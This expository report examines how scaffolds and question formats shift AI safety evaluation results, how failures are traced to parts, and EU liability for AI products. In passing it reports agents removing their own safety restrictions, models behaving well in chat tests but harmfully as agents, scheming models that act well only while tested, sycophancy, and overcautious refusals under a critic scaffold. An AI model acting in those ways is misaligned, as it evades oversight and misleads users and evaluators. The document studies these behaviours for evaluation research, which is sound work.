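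One possible explanation is that some sub-questions repeated the user's political views or opinions. This happened in 50% of Opus's runs and 26% of Llama's. Opus answered independently in 19% of the runs with such sub-questions and 46% of the runs without them. For Llama, the figures were 12% and 36%. The questions in the two groups may have differed in other ways, so the repetition may not have caused the difference.

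#### Why Gringras writes of "measured" safety

A separate experiment gave five of the models the same 220 questions with and without answer choices. Without choices, the share of safe answers rose from 94.3% to 99.2% on BBQ and from 33.7% to 53.3% on sycophancy. The format also changed which model was least sycophantic. With choices it was GPT-5.2 (57% independent answers, against 42% for Opus), and without them it was Opus (75%, against 60% for GPT-5.2).

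A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open ones, so the gaps combine the effects of format and scoring. Gringras therefore refers to measured safety, because a model has no single sycophancy rate that both tests measure.

Removing the choices raised the scores in this experiment but lowered them in map-reduce, probably because map-reduce still has to end with one of the original choices. Its workers answer an open question, often with less context, and the final call has to match their answers to choices the workers weren't given.

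Scoring rules can create apparent misalignment too. Gringras counted unreadable multiple-choice answers as unsafe, and 5.7% of Opus's answers under map-reduce were unreadable. Excluding these answers reduces Opus's loss on the multiple-choice sets from 14.7 points to 10.7. In an earlier version of the study, a program that looked for words signaling a refusal measured a 14.2-point decline in DeepSeek's handling of borderline requests, whereas a language-model judge measured a 3.6-point improvement.

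The critic scaffold created a real fault, rather than an artefact, by making models too cautious to give answers stated in the passage. Accuracy on BBQ questions whose passage gives the answer fell from 84.9% to 67.9% under this scaffold, although no choices had gone missing. A follow-up kept the number of calls the same and varied only the instructions. Strong instructions to look for bias lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by 2 to 22 points. Where the passage gave the answer, the share of "can't be determined" replies rose from 9% to 32%. With minimal instructions, accuracy changed by less than 4 points.

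Two features of the study limit how far its results generalize. Gringras built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, though map-reduce still lowered the average by 5.6 points when that model was excluded. The scaffolds were also simple and made for the experiment. In a small trial with DeepSeek on 50 BBQ questions, Gringras's map-reduce lowered the score by 28 points, while a version built with LangChain, a popular toolkit, lowered it by only 4. The LangChain version showed every worker the original question.

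### Do questionnaire answers predict what an agent does?

Many safety tests describe a situation and ask a model what it would do. One widely cited test tells the model it is a babysitter and asks it to choose between keeping the child safe and exposing the child to something lethal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such answers reveal little about an agent built on the same model. A tester who treats them as evidence about agents has to assume "scaffold-generalization", meaning that the model's behavior inside a scaffold matches its questionnaire answers.

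They give four reasons to doubt this assumption:

- **Inputs:** A questionnaire states the morally important facts in a few sentences, while an agent has to find them. In their example, the news that a newer version will replace the model sits in one email, among lunch plans and a fire-safety policy.
- **Outputs:** The model picks from a short list of answers, while an agent builds up its own sequence of actions, each of which may look harmless.
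- **Interaction:** A questionnaire usually ends after one reply, while an agent reacts to the results of what it has done.
- **Internal processing:** The scaffold adds memory, planning and prompts that direct the model's reasoning.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's most direct evidence comes from studies that compare how models behave in chat and as agents. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models which usually refuse harmful requests in a chat often carry them out as agents. MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a misaligned model with human feedback, after which it behaved well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. Other evidence in the paper is less relevant. For example, one scaffold raised a model's success at a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%, but this concerns the model's ability rather than its inclinations. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case preliminary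 and say that whether the assumption holds is still an open empirical question.

The format experiment gives another reason to distrust questionnaires, since changing the form of a question can change the result even without an agent. It also complicates comparisons between chats and agents. If the two tests use different formats and graders, those differences may explain part of the gap.

The same doubt applies to safety training. Developers mostly train models on short exchanges, and good behaviour there may not carry over to a scaffold. Training inside one scaffold may not be enough either, because integrators can build others that the model provider has never seen.

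### Values that shift with the scaffold

*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on what they do instead of what they say they would do. It has 4,335 tasks in 394 simulated environments. Each task sets two values against each other without telling the agent, and a language model scores the agent's actions for both values. Psychologists checked the tasks and the scoring rules.

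Most of the study covers 14 models in ReAct, but the researchers also ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 in Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw. Among the 93 combinations of a model and a value, the score varied across the four scaffolds by more than 1 point in 74% and by more than 2 points in 26%.

The direction of a scaffold's effect often depended on the model. Switching from ReAct to Codex lowered GPT-5.4's score for closed-mindedness from 5.96 to 3.29 but raised Kimi's from 4.18 to 7.67, so no single correction for the effect of Codex could work for every model. OpenClaw moved conformity from seventh to second among Sonnet's priorities.

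Dong and colleagues compare these shifts with the differences between models, whose average scores within a set of values differed by only 0.33 to 1.25 points. This comparison may overstate the scaffold's importance, because averaging over many values smooths out large differences. On a single value, respect for authority, Grok 4.20 scored 7.80 and Gemini 3 Flash 2.09 in the same scaffold. The results show that the scaffold matters, but not that it matters more than the model. The study also does not explain what caused the shifts, and some may reflect how well each model works with a scaffold's tools.

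An integrator can also change an agent's priorities on purpose. The researchers asked each of the three models to follow a new order of five moral values, chosen to be far from its usual one. With an instruction in the prompt, the models put an average of 1.3 values in the right place, hardly better than the 1 expected from a random order. With a "skill", a set of instructions built into the scaffold, they averaged 3.7. That figure is somewhat inflated because it uses the best scaffold for each model, but GPT-5.4 in Codex matched the whole order.

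### What a result says about the model

A patient cares whether a hospital tool as a whole behaves well, not whether the model inside would misbehave without its filters. A reliable filter that makes a system behave well is a real safety benefit, but the system's good behavior doesn't show that the model would behave as well elsewhere. A report that gave only EvoCUA-8B's result with its monitor would badly mislead anyone planning to use the model in another scaffold.

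The scaffold can change even if the integrator does nothing, because some agents now rewrite their own scaffolds to improve their results. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) warns that such an agent may remove safety restrictions from its scaffold. It recommends keeping safeguards in parts the agent cannot modify and reviewing the new code before using it.

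A tester would need to find the same behaviour in several scaffolds and question formats, and in repeated runs, before claiming that a model has a stable disposition. Opus's large loss under map-reduce does not show a stable tendency towards biased or false answers, since restoring the choices brought it back to within 3 answers of its direct score. Llama's gain does not show that it resists flattery either, since it gave independent answers to only 11% of the same questions in a direct call.

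A bad result is still a fact about the system that produced it. Gringras calls the map-reduce loss "operationally real" because anyone who tests these models in that scaffold will see it. Misalignment created by a scaffold also reveals how the model behaves, as Sonnet's subtask results show that it will follow a harmful sequence when the steps look routine. Any scaffold that splits up work could trigger this behaviour.

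These experiments cover bias, sycophancy, truthfulness, refusal, values and harm during everyday computer tasks. None tested for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers don't want. Scheming would make both inferences harder, because a model that recognised a test could behave well until the test was over. Gringras cites evidence that leading models are getting better at telling tests from real use. If a scaffold appears only in tests, a model could use it to recognise the test.

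## Which part should an evaluation test, and can a failure be traced to one part?

An evaluator can test a model almost on its own, a finished product, or something in between. The choice affects which claims the results can support, and it matters when someone has to work out what to fix after a failure. Researchers can often measure how much each part of a system contributes on average. Tracing a particular failure to one part is harder, and sometimes the fault lies in how two parts fit together.

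### Is safety a property of the model?

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. In one of their examples, a phishing email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a link. The harm is in the linked page, which is not part of the model's input. A model that refused to write such emails would also have to refuse ordinary business email.

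They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, in tools such as email scanners and lists of malicious websites. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) starts from the same problem and proposes giving the safety system hard-to-fake facts about the user, such as a verified institutional affiliation.

The phishing argument is weaker for agents, because an agent that builds a whole campaign, including the fake login page, has the missing context. But a scaffold can remove that context, as happened when Claude Sonnet received a list of subtasks instead of the original instruction.

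The legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe replied to the essay within weeks in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. O'Keefe (2024) accepts that some safeguards belong in the system or its surroundings, but argues that others make sense in the model and that it is unhelpful to rule out either kind entirely.

Testing models also has practical advantages. If 1,000 firms each build a scaffold that could run on any of ten models, testing every pairing would take 10,000 evaluations. Testing only the models would take ten, and every firm could use the results. A model with public weights can outlast any scaffold, because anyone can keep a copy and write new software around it. If training makes a model refuse a dangerous request, at least part of that protection carries over to products whose integrators took no precautions.

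Narayanan and Kapoor accept some of this. They want models to refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful in any context, and they say their argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias than to misuse. The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Both also write mainly about where to put safeguards rather than where to test. Even if an email scanner is the best defence against phishing, testing the model can show how persuasive its emails have become.

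### Two deployments with the same weights

In the Oxford position paper *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) imagine two medical services that use the same model to answer a question about a drug interaction. One passes the question straight to the model. The other uses a scaffold that makes the model ask about the patient's history, medication and allergies before answering. The services behave differently even though the model's weights are identical, so no test of the model alone could distinguish them.

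Their formula, B = f(M, S, C), has the same form as the one for the hospital tool. The model M determines the deployed behaviour B only if the scaffold S and the context C are fixed or make no difference.

The argument is valid, but it shows only that a model test cannot settle how a product will behave. The test can still be informative, depending on how much scaffolds change the behaviour in question. In ShellBench, for example, average scores varied far more between models than between scaffolds. Product tests are limited in the same way, because two hospitals can use an identical product on different patients.

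#### What the benchmarks leave out

Vishwarupe and colleagues then examined 16 well-known benchmarks. Two outside coders rated how fully each one measured eight aspects of working with a user, from 0 (absent) to 2 (explicitly measured), and agreed on 120 of the 128 ratings. None measured whether an answer helps the user check it, for instance by stating its assumptions. Only τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, scored above 0 on the user's control over how the model works, and it scored 1.

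Realistic data didn't guarantee a realistic test. Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models in live conversations, but it scored 1 point in total against Chatbot Arena's 4. Filtering the conversations to single prompts removed most of the interaction.

The audit is good evidence about these benchmarks but weaker evidence about safety testing in general. Some of the 16, such as the exam-style MMLU-Pro, were never meant to measure alignment, and none is a safety test for agents that operate a computer. The eight aspects also come largely from research on how people work with software. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that a different starting point would have produced a different audit.

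#### Three models, four prompts

Their experiment used 15 medical, legal and technical questions, 12 of which left out important details. Three models answered every question under four system prompts, producing 180 transcripts. The coders did not know which prompt produced each transcript. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 2, how well the answers to the 12 incomplete questions helped the user check those answers.

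| Model | Plain prompt | Ask for missing details | Propose a plan first | Help the user check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The last prompt included instructions to state uncertainty and assumptions and to suggest ways of checking the answer, and the coders scored whether the model had done so. Claude's perfect score therefore shows mainly that it followed instructions. More surprisingly, the same instructions made no difference to GPT-4o, and Llama did best with the plain prompt, although Llama's differences could be chance (p = 0.063). GPT-4o's result may not hold for other questions, because the paper illustrates the four prompts with GPT-4o conversations from outside the experiment, and in one of them the model follows all of the last prompt's instructions.

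The "scaffolds" in this experiment were only prompts, without tools or memory, and each average in the table comes from 12 answers. The results still show that an integrator cannot assume a safety prompt tested on one model will work on another.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also propose that evidence from a lower level, such as a model test, sets an upper bound on claims about a deployed system. Their results contradict this, since Claude scored 0.42 with the plain prompt and 2.00 with the last one. A model test can make a product look either worse or better than it is. More usefully, they suggest replacing a claim that a model "is aligned" with its score on a named measure, in a named scaffold and context.

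### Swapping parts

The simplest way to find out what a part does is to change it and keep everything else the same. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) built a scaffold for medical tasks with three switches. These control whether the model summarises old messages, whether it keeps a written plan, and whether it sees all its tools or has to search for them.

Such a test can miss a part's effect if the part never runs. For example, summarising will look useless on tasks too short to fill the model's context window. The result may also depend on the other parts, so a feature that helps one model may hinder another.

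To check for this, researchers can run every model in every scaffold, which statisticians call a factorial design. Wang, Zhao and Ding ran five models in five scaffolds on 107 tasks, three times each, for a total of 8,025 runs. They then divided the variation in average scores into four components:

total variation = model + scaffold + interaction + variation between repeated runs

The scaffold and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the total. Gemma 4, for example, answered 49% of questions about long patient histories correctly in the ZeroClaw scaffold and 77% in Codex. Scaffolds usually differed more in how often they produced an answer than in how good the answers were, which suggests that some low scores reflect unfinished work more than poor medical reasoning.

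Leaderboards often lack this design. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) notes that if a scaffold appears on only one benchmark, its general effect cannot be separated from how well it suits that benchmark.

Shares of variation also need careful interpretation, because they depend on whether researchers analyse individual answers or averages. In Gringras's safety experiment, the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation, even though map-reduce lowered the safety score by 7.3 points. Gringras analysed individual answers, which vary widely from question to question, whereas Wang, Zhao and Ding averaged over tasks first. The two percentages therefore don't show that scaffolds matter more in medicine than in safety.

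### Dividing the credit for an improvement

Suppose a company upgrades both the model and the scaffold of its system, and tests all four combinations.

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 55 |
| New model | 50 | 75 |

The two upgrades together add 35 points. If the company installs the new model first, the model adds 10 points and the scaffold then adds 25. If it installs the new scaffold first, the scaffold adds 15 and the model then adds 20. Working backward from the finished system doesn't settle the split either. Restoring only the old model lowers the score by 20 points and restoring only the old scaffold lowers it by 25, so the two upgrades would get credit for 45 points, more than the 35 points gained.

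The order matters because the upgrades work better together. Separately they add 10 and 15 points, but together they add 35, so 10 of those points appear only when the company has both.

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such gains, which is to average each part's contribution over every possible order:

model = (10 + 20) / 2 = 15

scaffold = (15 + 25) / 2 = 20

This splits the 10 joint points equally. For n parts, let v(S) be the score with only the parts in set S upgraded. The Shapley value of part i is

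φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i. The values always add up to the total gain, and a part that never changes the score gets nothing.

The calculation needs a score for every combination of parts, so five parts require 32 scores and ten require 1,024. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five common scaffold parts around a small Llama model. On HotpotQA, the score measures how closely an answer matches the correct one, from 0 to 1. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it is the share of correct answers.

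| Part | Shapley value, HotpotQA | Shapley value, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection on each step | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

Planning lowered the score on average in both tests, but its effect varied widely between combinations of parts. In the full system on GSM8K, removing planning raised accuracy from 24% to 42%, a change about three times as large as its Shapley value. The effects also varied with the model. On HotpotQA, adding reflection to tool use lowered the small model's score by 0.072 and raised a larger Llama model's score by the same amount. With Claude Haiku 4.5, all the combinations Liu tried scored almost the same. Shapley values therefore describe a particular set of parts on a particular test, and an integrator who changes the model has to recalculate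 them.

### Why credit isn't blame

A Shapley value is a share of the difference between two systems, so it depends on the system chosen as the baseline. A forecasting system may do much better than a constant forecast without improving on the market price in its prompt. Even with a sensible baseline, a share of the credit can be a poor guide to which part made a mistake.

One example is the outdated correction described earlier, which turned 70% into 81%. The old model needed it, but the new one didn't. The table shows the error in forecasts of 70%.

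| | Without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 11 points too low | Right |
| New model | Right | 11 points too high |

If the baseline is the old model without the correction, the error is the same size there as in the final system, 11 points, so the total change is zero. The correction removes 11 points of error with the old model and adds 11 with the new one, so its Shapley value is zero. The new model's value is also zero. This calculation therefore attributes none of the displayed forecast's 11-point error to either part.

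If the baseline is instead the system that ran the day before the switch, only the model changed. All 11 points are then blamed on the new model, even though it is better calibrated than the old one.

The mistake was combining these two parts. The integrator should probably be held responsible, since it could have refitted the correction before switching models, unless the model provider replaced the model without notice. Blame depends on what each party had agreed to do, what it knew and what it could have prevented, and test scores don't measure any of these. Courts also have their own rules for proving causation.

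### Replaying a failed run

Average effects don't explain why a system failed a particular patient. To investigate a single run, a developer can restore the system to its state before some step, change that step and let the run continue. If the outcome changes, the step may have mattered. But agents behave partly at random, so the second attempt might have succeeded even without the change. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) warns that one pair of continuations doesn't establish what an action caused.

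Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, deal with this by adding a placebo. They replay the run five times with a new action and five times with the agent's original action, and calculate

causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action.

One study tested 13 models on 62 failures by agents in the simulated back office of an online shop. Each model read the log of a failed run and proposed one replacement action. As a placebo, the study replayed the original action from a random step, and 27.7% of these replays succeeded. Without this comparison, many useless changes would have looked like repairs. Grok 4.7 achieved the largest average repair, 51.3 points, but no difference between models was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

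In one of these runs, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and send an email about it. The run failed because the email was missing or incomplete. The models proposed repairs at three different steps:

| Change | Successes with the change | Successes with the original action |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a particular order at step 34 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Issue a different refund at step 42 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
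| Send a different email at step 43 (best versions) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

A change at either step 34 or step 43 could rescue the run, so neither step is the only cause of the failure. Canale and Soulis note that they measure whether an intervention works, which does not necessarily identify where the failure began.

These replays change the agent's action, which the model and scaffold produce together. To separate their effects, a developer can change only what the scaffold shows the model. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a method that keeps the run fixed up to a chosen step, edits the model's context there, and compares several next actions from the original and edited contexts.

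*TRACE* (2026) describes a case in which researchers gave an agent an instruction file with an outdated limit. The file told the agent to use the standard payment process for invoices under $50,000, but the company's actual limit was $25,000, so the agent sent a $45,000 invoice through the standard process by mistake. In the log, this looks like the agent's error. If the agent chose the right process after someone corrected the file, the developer would know to fix the scaffold.

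A developer can replay a run only if they can restore the earlier state. A hospital could not replay a run on live records after the tool had booked appointments and sent messages, so it would need a realistic copy of its systems.

### Can a language model find the faulty step?

Because replay takes a lot of compute, researchers have also asked language models to read the log of a failed run and name the agent and step responsible. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark for this purpose, with failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The paper defines an error as decisive if correcting it would turn failure into success, and counts the earliest one when several qualify.

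The definition settles some cases by convention. Suppose one agent misreads a lab result and a second agent, whose job is to check it, misses the mistake. Correcting either agent would save the task, but the benchmark counts only the first agent's error as the cause. The definition also assumes that the agents act correctly after the correction, but real agents may make another mistake.

In Zhang, Yin and colleagues' study, three experts chose the decisive errors by reading the logs, without replaying the runs. This took them 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15–30% of their initial choices.

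The table compares early results with those that *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports for newer models. Each cell gives the percentage of cases in which the model identified the right agent, then the percentage in which it identified the right step. The GPT-4o figures are averages of tests in which the model was given the correct answer to the task and tests in which it was not.

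| Method or model | Shorter logs: agent / step | Longer logs: agent / step |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29 / 19 | 12 / 4 |
| GPT-4o, reading the whole log | 53 / 13 | 54 / 4 |
| GPT-4o, reading one step at a time | 31 / 20 | 34 / 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65 / 52 | 68 / 36 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67 / 51 | 82 / 36 |

Averaged over all settings, the best early methods identified the agent responsible for a failure in 53.5% of cases and the responsible step in 14.2%. The newer models are clearly better, but they still miss the step in about half of the shorter logs and almost two thirds of the longer ones. Small differences between these models mean little because, judging from the percentages, Zheng and colleagues used only 28 longer logs.

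Zheng and colleagues also found that small models' internal activations contain more information about the faulty step than their answers do. On the shorter logs, a simple classifier using a Qwen model's activations found the step in 48% of cases, compared with 14% for the best way of asking the model. But the classifier was trained on other labels from the benchmark, so it may partly have learned where the experts tended to place errors.

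#### Better labels and their problems

Later benchmarks are designed to establish the cause more firmly. According to *ReCast* (2026), the 12,326 failures in Who&When Pro come from successful runs in which the researchers inserted one error, keeping only the cases where the error made the run fail. This gives each failure a known cause, but inserted errors may look unnatural. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in Who&When Pro that help reveal the answer. On another benchmark, AFTraj, it found that a simple classifier that saw one turn at a time matched GPT-4.1 overall. The classifier did better on inserted errors and worse on natural ones, so changing the mix of errors would change the ranking.

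A judge can also score well by exploiting the position of the labeled steps. Canale and Soulis cite a study by Naagarajan and Streif in which always naming the last step was right in 67–96% of cases on existing benchmarks. The same strategy did little better than chance on failures where replay could confirm the decisive step. In Canale and Soulis's own test, forcing GPT-6.1 Sol to change the last step reduced its repair score by 17 points.

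Incomplete logs are another obstacle to tracing failures. Many record what each agent wrote but not what it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduced TraceElephant, a benchmark that also includes the inputs, and *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) reports that these full records improved attribution by up to 76.5%. An integrator that wants to trace failures should therefore store the exact context each agent had when it acted.

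Even with complete records, a failure may need more than one label. *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) classified 391 errors in agents' runs and found that 33% were root errors, 40% had spread from earlier ones, and 27% had made existing problems worse. Someone fixing the system may want to know about all three kinds, since a better check could stop an error from spreading even if the original mistake remains. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accordingly collects several perspectives on each failure.

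Correctly identifying the agent that failed narrows the search, but it doesn't show whether to fix the model or the scaffold. An "agent" in these benchmarks is a model with its prompt and tools, so the fault could be in the model provider's part or the integrator's.

### Which test fits which claim?

To find the most a model can do, evaluators need to test it with many strong scaffolds and generous budgets. The best result is a lower bound, since a better scaffold may exist. The top score in a large search is also partly due to luck, so evaluators need to retest the winning scaffold on new tasks. For dangerous abilities such as hacking, Narayanan and Kapoor want outside groups to lead this work. A developer that built a powerful attack system around its own model might have to admit that it was knowingly releasing something attackers could use.

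A claim about the model's own tendencies needs results from many ordinary scaffolds and question formats instead of the best one.

For calibration, the test has to cover the figure that people see and the decisions they base on it. In *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024) simulated self-driving cars. One design kept more closely to its lane when its predictions about other traffic were uncertain. Its overall driving cost stayed within the limit for every input error they tried, but its safety cost, based on the distance to other vehicles, exceeded it for all of them. The uncertainty estimate was the same in both cases, so its usefulness depended on what the designers wanted the car to achieve.

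They also show how to work backwards from a requirement for the whole system to one for a single part:

P(system fails) = Σ P(system fails | calibration error k) × P(calibration error k)

Suppose the hospital can accept missed follow-ups for 5% of high-risk patients. The tool misses 1% of these patients when the model's calibration error is small and 20% when the error is large. If x is the share of high-risk patients for whom the error is large, then 0.01(1 − x) + 0.20x must stay below 0.05, so x must be below about 21%. The integrator can use this limit to screen new models, but it has to measure the 1% and 20% rates again if it changes the scaffold.

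The claim that a deployed product is safe is the hardest to support, because it covers the model, the scaffold and the people who use them. Supporting it requires testing the exact configuration, with its real tools and permissions, and testing again after every significant change.

| Claim | What to test | What to vary | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This model can reach at least this level" | The model in the strongest scaffolds available | Scaffold, tools and budget | Treating the best result so far as a ceiling |
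| "This model tends to behave this way" | The same model version in many settings | Scaffold, question format and repeated runs | Generalising from one scaffold or questionnaire |
| "When the tool shows 10%, about 10% happen" | The displayed figure against real outcomes | Patient group, site and time period | Testing the raw forecasts, or omitting a simple baseline |
| "This product is safe to use here" | The exact configuration, with its users and safeguards | Realistic misuse, unusual inputs and failed safeguards | Relying on the model's safety score, or on a test of an earlier version |

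## Who is liable when the assembled system causes harm?

Finding the part that failed doesn't settle who has to pay. Suppose a tool shows a patient's readmission risk as 10%, the patient gets no follow-up visit, and an infection that a visit would have caught becomes serious. The software firm that built the tool, the AI company that supplied the model and the hospital could each blame the other two. New European Union rules will generally let the patient claim compensation from the software firm, no matter which part of its tool was defective, and sometimes from the AI company as well. In the United States, liability depends mostly on state law, though some bills in Congress would make AI developers pay and others would shield them.

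### Europe's new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets out the new rules and replaces a directive from 1985. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 rules continue to govern older products. Member states have to implement the directive in national law by 9 December 2026, so the patient would sue under a member state's law.

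Liability under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) doesn't depend on fault. The patient has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. The directive's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles, confirm that software is a product even when customers use it over the internet, and that the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer.

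Only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation. They can claim for death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damaged property, and for lost data that they don't use professionally. Pure financial loss, a breach of privacy or discrimination is not enough on its own.

| Party | When it is liable under the directive | A defence it could raise |
|---|---|---|
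| Software firm, as maker of the whole tool | The tool is defective, even if the defect comes from a component the firm built in | Nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge then available |
| AI company, as maker of a component | The model is defective and made the tool defective | The tool's design, or the firm's instructions, caused the defect |
| Anyone who substantially modifies the tool outside the firm's control and then supplies it or puts it into service | The modified tool is defective | The defect is in a part the modification didn't affect |
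| Hospital, as user | Not liable, unless it built or substantially modified the tool | National rules on medical negligence apply instead |

A modification is "substantial" if it counts as such under product-safety law. Where that law sets no threshold, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that wasn't foreseen in the maker's first risk assessment, and must create a new hazard or increase the risk. A hospital that raises its follow-up threshold from 20% to 25% probably hasn't modified the tool substantially, especially if the firm offers the threshold as a setting. A hospital that rewrites the aggregation rule could become a manufacturer. One that builds its own tool around a rented model is a manufacturer from the start, because the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use.

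When both the software firm and the AI company are liable for the same damage, they are liable "jointly and severally", so the patient can collect the full amount from either. The company that pays can try to recover a share from the other under national law. No contract between the two companies can limit what the patient receives.

Contracts can affect how the companies divide the compensation. A small software company that supplies a component can ask the integrator to waive its right to recover the money from the supplier. This rule protects small suppliers from large integrators, so it would not help a small integrator that rents its model from a large AI company.

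The patient has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company liable for it. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to emerge. The start of the three-year period matters here because a patient who never learns that software doubled the log-odds may not suspect a defect.

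### How a patient could prove the defect

A patient has almost none of the relevant evidence. If they show that their claim is plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. According to the recitals, this can include new documents that the defendant must compile from existing material. The court can protect trade secrets, but if the defendant fails to disclose what it must, the court presumes that the product was defective.

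The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Lacking a legally required logging function counts as failing a safety requirement. If the product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

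A further presumption applies in technically complex cases. If proof remains excessively difficult after disclosure, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. Under the recitals, which give AI as an example, the patient need not explain how the system's characteristics make proof difficult. Defendants can rebut all of these presumptions, so the burden of proof is lighter but still starts with the patient.

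Disclosure is useful only if someone kept the evidence. The software firm doesn't have the AI company's training data, and it may never have stored the five raw forecasts behind each displayed figure. The directive leaves it to national law whether courts can order disclosure from companies outside the lawsuit, so the patient has a practical reason to sue both companies. If the raw forecasts weren't kept, the patient may still be able to use the presumption for complex cases, but the software firm will struggle to show that the AI company should share the cost.

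### What the AI Act adds

Unlike product liability, the EU's AI Act imposes duties before any damage occurs. The provider of a general-purpose model has to document it and give integrators the information they need to understand what it can and can't do. If the hospital tool counts as "high-risk", as medical software often would, the software firm has heavier duties as the system's provider. It has to manage risks, test the system, state its accuracy, make it log events, and design it so that people can oversee it. The hospital, as the "deployer", has to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, and monitor its performance.

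A hospital or another company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, modifies it substantially, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A firm that builds a scaffold around someone else's model becomes the provider of the resulting system, but not of the model.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system. Until then, a patient can't use a breach of the high-risk duties to have a system presumed defective, but they could still rely on other safety law, such as the rules for medical devices.

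The AI Act does not itself give injured people a right to compensation. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people sue over harm caused by someone's fault, but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after incidents involving AI agents, including some during testing. For now, a patient who blames the hospital's carelessness has to rely on national law.

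### Is a miscalibrated probability a defect?

Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the maker presents the product, how people can be expected to use it, and who its users are. The definition doesn't mention calibration, so a court would have to decide whether an inaccurate probability makes a medical tool unsafe.

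The software firm might first argue that "10%" is information, which the recitals exclude from the definition of a product. The EU's Court of Justice relied on a similar distinction under the old directive in 2021, when it held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The argument looks weaker for the hospital tool, because the wrong figure came from running software on a patient's record and, according to the recitals, software can cause damage when it runs. No court has yet ruled on the point under the new directive.

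The patient would also need data on other patients, since one bad outcome after a 10% forecast does not show that the forecast was wrong. In the earlier example, 50 of 200 such patients came back instead of the expected 20. That difference is about seven standard deviations, far too large to be chance.

Even a large miscalibration doesn't necessarily affect anyone's safety. The hospital arranges follow-up visits for patients whose estimated risk is above 20%. Extremizing, which doubles the log-odds, moves every average between 20% and 33% below that threshold, so those patients lose a visit. An average of 12% becomes 2%, which is also badly wrong, but those patients wouldn't have received a visit anyway. If the tool overstated the risk instead, the main result would be unnecessary visits, and the directive doesn't cover their cost to the hospital as damage.

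The directive also tells courts to consider whether a product designed to prevent damage fails to do so, and the recitals give the example of a smoke alarm. A readmission tool has a similar purpose, but even a perfectly calibrated one gives low risk estimates to some people who later fall ill. A patient would have a better case if the tool consistently missed people whom the same data could have identified. The existence of a better competing tool would not by itself make this one defective.

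The firm couldn't avoid liability just by adding a warning that "figures may be inaccurate", because, according to the recitals, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A court could reasonably find a defect if a systematic error was large enough to change foreseeable decisions about care. A small calibration error that changed nobody's treatment probably wouldn't be a defect.

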